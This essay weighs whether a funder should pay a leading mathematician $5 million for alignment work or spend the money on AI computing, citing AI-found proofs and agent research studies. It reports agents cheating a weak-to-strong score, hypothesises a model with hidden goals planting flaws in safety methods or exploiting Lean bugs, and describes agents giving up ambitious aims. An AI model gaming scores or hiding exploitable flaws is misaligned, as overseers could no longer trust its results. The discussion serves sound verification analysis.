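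Alpöge's part in the proof matters for the offer. Marcus argues that AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, 2026). In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), Alpöge says he had been combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and steered Claude to the right comparable situation, after which it "far outpaced" him. But most of the more than 370 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Torres's digest of reactions to the proof (*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

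Alpöge was also working on a problem in number theory, a field he knew deeply enough to have instincts about which idea to try. A medallist new to alignment would not have those instincts.

### What a result costs

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives a price for one piece of expert mathematical work. HAWK, a method of signing digital messages, was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematical structure that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

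Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing. The one researcher who worked with Claude knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

A funder could pay for 50 projects like that with $5 million. The project cost about $1,700 an hour, not far below the $2,500 an hour for Colbourn's fellow, so the saving comes from how much a team of AI agents can do in 60 hours.

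However, the $100,000 covers only the computing for a successful attempt. A funder would also have to pay for failed attempts and for the people running the projects. Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. Claude spent a week improving the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the new attack was correct. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it worked.

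Other people had also done preparatory work on the HAWK problem. HAWK's designers had published an exact specification, and earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would permit an attack. Few alignment problems have had this much preparation, so $5 million wouldn't buy 50 comparable results about alignment.

Harder problems can cost far more. In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars" and used roughly 10,000 agents. The cost is comparable to Colbourn's fee, but OpenAI had started work only about a week before the announcement.

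### Whether great provers are still worth a premium

If someone has already stated part of the alignment problem as a theorem, a funder should now try AI before hiring a medallist. A success in the worked example was worth $500 million, but a single theorem would usually be worth much less. If it is worth a hundredth as much, or $5 million, spending $100,000 on computing breaks even at a 2% chance of a proof. A fellow paid $5 million who produced nothing else would have to be certain of finding a proof to break even.

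AI that proves theorems weakens the case for paying mathematicians whose main gift is solving problems that others have stated. But great mathematicians can also use AI, as Alpöge did, and may get more out of it than others do.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some evidence of how much a newer model helps researchers, though not mathematicians. In this pilot, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave people eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two versions of Claude. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If alignment theory sped up by as much, a medallist's year would be worth more, but so would the year of each of the 20 junior researchers a funder could hire for the same money. AI would strengthen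 the case for the medallist only if it helped more talented researchers more, and the pilot wasn't designed to test that.

### What mathematicians would give up

Tsimerman doesn't expect his profession to survive in its present form. A mathematician who agrees gives up less by spending a year on alignment, and so should be more likely to accept an offer. The $5 million also becomes less necessary, because someone who already wants to leave mathematics doesn't need that much money to do so.

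Other mathematicians may have more to do than ever. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would fill about 60,000 ordinary pages, and Alpöge has not released a readable version. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years.

The same problem arises with shorter proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that an AI-written paper dwelt on routine preparation and then introduced the crucial step deep in the text, as if it were obvious. The accompanying Lean proof gave him no understanding. Someone with Scholze's talent for finding the right framework could be very useful in making such proofs understandable, so the mathematicians who look best suited to alignment may also be the ones most needed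 in mathematics.

AI also gives leading mathematicians other things to do. In early 2026 Tao co-founded the Foundation for Science and AI Research, which argues that AI needs scientific foundations as well as more computing power, according to a February roundup by Anthropic (2026). Tao is evidently willing to spend some time on the science of AI, but the foundation's founding essay presents that science as a way to make AI more capable, which is not what an AI-risk funder wants to pay for.

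### Choosing problems and judging answers

As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more which theorems people ask for. After OpenAI announced its ten results, other people got proofs for some of the same problems from models that were already available. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier to a result is asking the right question.

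Posing the problems was fairly easy in those cases, because mathematicians had stated them long before. Alignment has no comparable stock of problems, so the argument for hiring someone unusually good at choosing definitions still applies.

The AES project shows that some kinds of direction don't require genius. Claude at first wrote that nobody could improve on the best attacks, then searched for easy ones, and later proposed switching to a different cipher. The researcher sent a handful of short messages telling it to keep the target and look for something worth publishing. Claude worked for three more days and found the key idea. The researcher contributed ambition and persistence, and a funder can hire someone with those qualities for much less than $5 million.

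#### Tests of research judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested harder kinds of judgement. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an AI agent, which had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a major conference.

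The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six overall. Both agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Over dozens of revisions, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

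Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with a different model and saw nearly all the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access try to improve the training of a model, and none of them produced a fundamentally new method.

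The newest models do not seem to have closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work in November, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

#### When the research has a score

Agents have done much better on an alignment task with a clear measure of success. In this task, a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The aim is to bring the stronger model as close as possible to the performance it would reach with good labels. *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*, a summary of the experiment, reports that agents closed 97% of the gap at $22 per agent-hour, while the best human attempt closed 23%. The agents made faster progress when each began with a different, deliberately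 vague suggestion, because otherwise they converged on a few ideas.

This work is experimental, whereas most supporters of the offer have theory in mind. But it suggests that AI can do much of the search for solutions to an alignment problem once someone has found a way to score them. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, drew a similar lesson from the Riemann proof, and expected its methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

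Yudkowsky's objection to hiring geniuses from fields with clear feedback also applies to AI, which has made its most dramatic progress where a computer can check the answer. A funder who used AI instead of a leading mathematician would still need someone who could judge whether the work was good.

The person judging the AI's work needn't be a medallist. The graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study could judge the agents' papers because they had spent months on the same questions. An experienced alignment researcher is better placed to judge such work than a number theorist new to the field, so the growing value of judgement favours existing alignment researchers at least as much as eminent outsiders.

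It may not stay scarce for long, either. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters in July still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until the 2040s. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure, so tests from the summer are a weak guide to what AI will be able to do next year. Aaronson wrote that many of the smartest people he knows expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, within 12 to 18 months. If they are right, a mathematician who needed six months to learn alignment would have little time left to contribute, which is a reason to prefer people who can start at once.

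### Computing instead of people

A funder could spend the whole $5 million on computing. The table shows roughly what that would buy at these prices, excluding staff costs, and how to tell whether the spending had achieved anything.

| Purchase | Amount | How to judge the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A medallist's work at Colbourn's basic rate | 1 year | No agreed test |
| Projects like the attack on HAWK | 50 | Run the attack |
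| Agent time on the weak-to-strong task | 227,000 hours | Check the score, and look for cheating |
| Six-day attempts at a research paper | 1,700 | Ask experts to read each one |

At 2,000 hours a year, 227,000 agent-hours equals about 114 years of full-time work. Computing therefore looks like an obvious bargain for problems whose solutions can be scored. It could be a waste for open-ended research, because an expert reading one paper a day would need nearly seven working years to read 1,700, and Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers needed days for each. Agents could also produce far more of the clever-looking but misguided research that Colbourn feared than a few disappointing fellows could.

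Splitting the money seems better than spending it all on a mathematician or all on computing. A funder could pay an interested mathematician $500,000, the sum Aaronson once thought might justify a year's leave, and spend the other $4.5 million on computing. That would cover 45 projects that each cost as much as the HAWK attack, and the mathematician could choose the problems and read the results.

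OpenAI might provide some of the computing for free, because it tests new models on open research problems during development and a well-stated alignment problem could be a useful test. However, funders may not be able to buy access to the strongest models. OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes result with an internal model, and Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to raise the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, a few months before the full proof. A mathematician who wants to work with such models has a good reason to join a company, as Alpöge did, rather than accept a foundation's fellowship.

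### Whether anyone can trust the work

Using AI for alignment research means relying on the kind of system whose trustworthiness is in question. A model with hidden goals could produce a safety method with a flaw that it could later exploit. Even a well-behaved model could make a subtle mistake that its users cannot spot.

Machine-checked proof deals with much of this problem, because nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes volunteers' checks in the day after Alpöge's release. They confirmed that the formal statement was correct, that the code compiled, and that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written independently in different programming languages then accepted the proof. The volunteers ran these last checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files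 could not interfere.

Aaronson pointed out that bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses. He saw no sign that this was happening, and noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof also come with a formal proof, assuming only standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. This is probably as much assurance as anyone can get about a piece of mathematics.

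Checking that the theorem states the right thing is harder than checking its proof. Experts have carefully vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's shared library, but no one has a vetted formal statement of "this model will do what its developers intend". Suppose an AI proves that a model fails less than once in a million uses on inputs drawn from some distribution. The checker can confirm the proof, but not that the distribution resembles what people will type or that the definition of "fails" covers everything they should fear. If the AI also wrote those definitions, its users still have to trust it.

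Translation between ordinary language and Lean can also go wrong. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A funder could not, therefore, rely on the Lean proof to confirm the written one.

No tool can check experiments the way Lean checks proofs. In the weak-to-strong study, some agents found ways to cheat the score, and limiting how often they could submit answers just made them more strategic. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduces a test for research agents, notes that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. People would have to repeat the important experiments, or at least inspect the records closely.

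Mathematicians could do much of the remaining work by writing definitions, looking for cases the definitions miss, and checking that a theorem means what its users think it means. They would need to learn how real models behave. A team of less famous mathematicians who checked one another's definitions would probably catch more mistakes than one medallist working alone.
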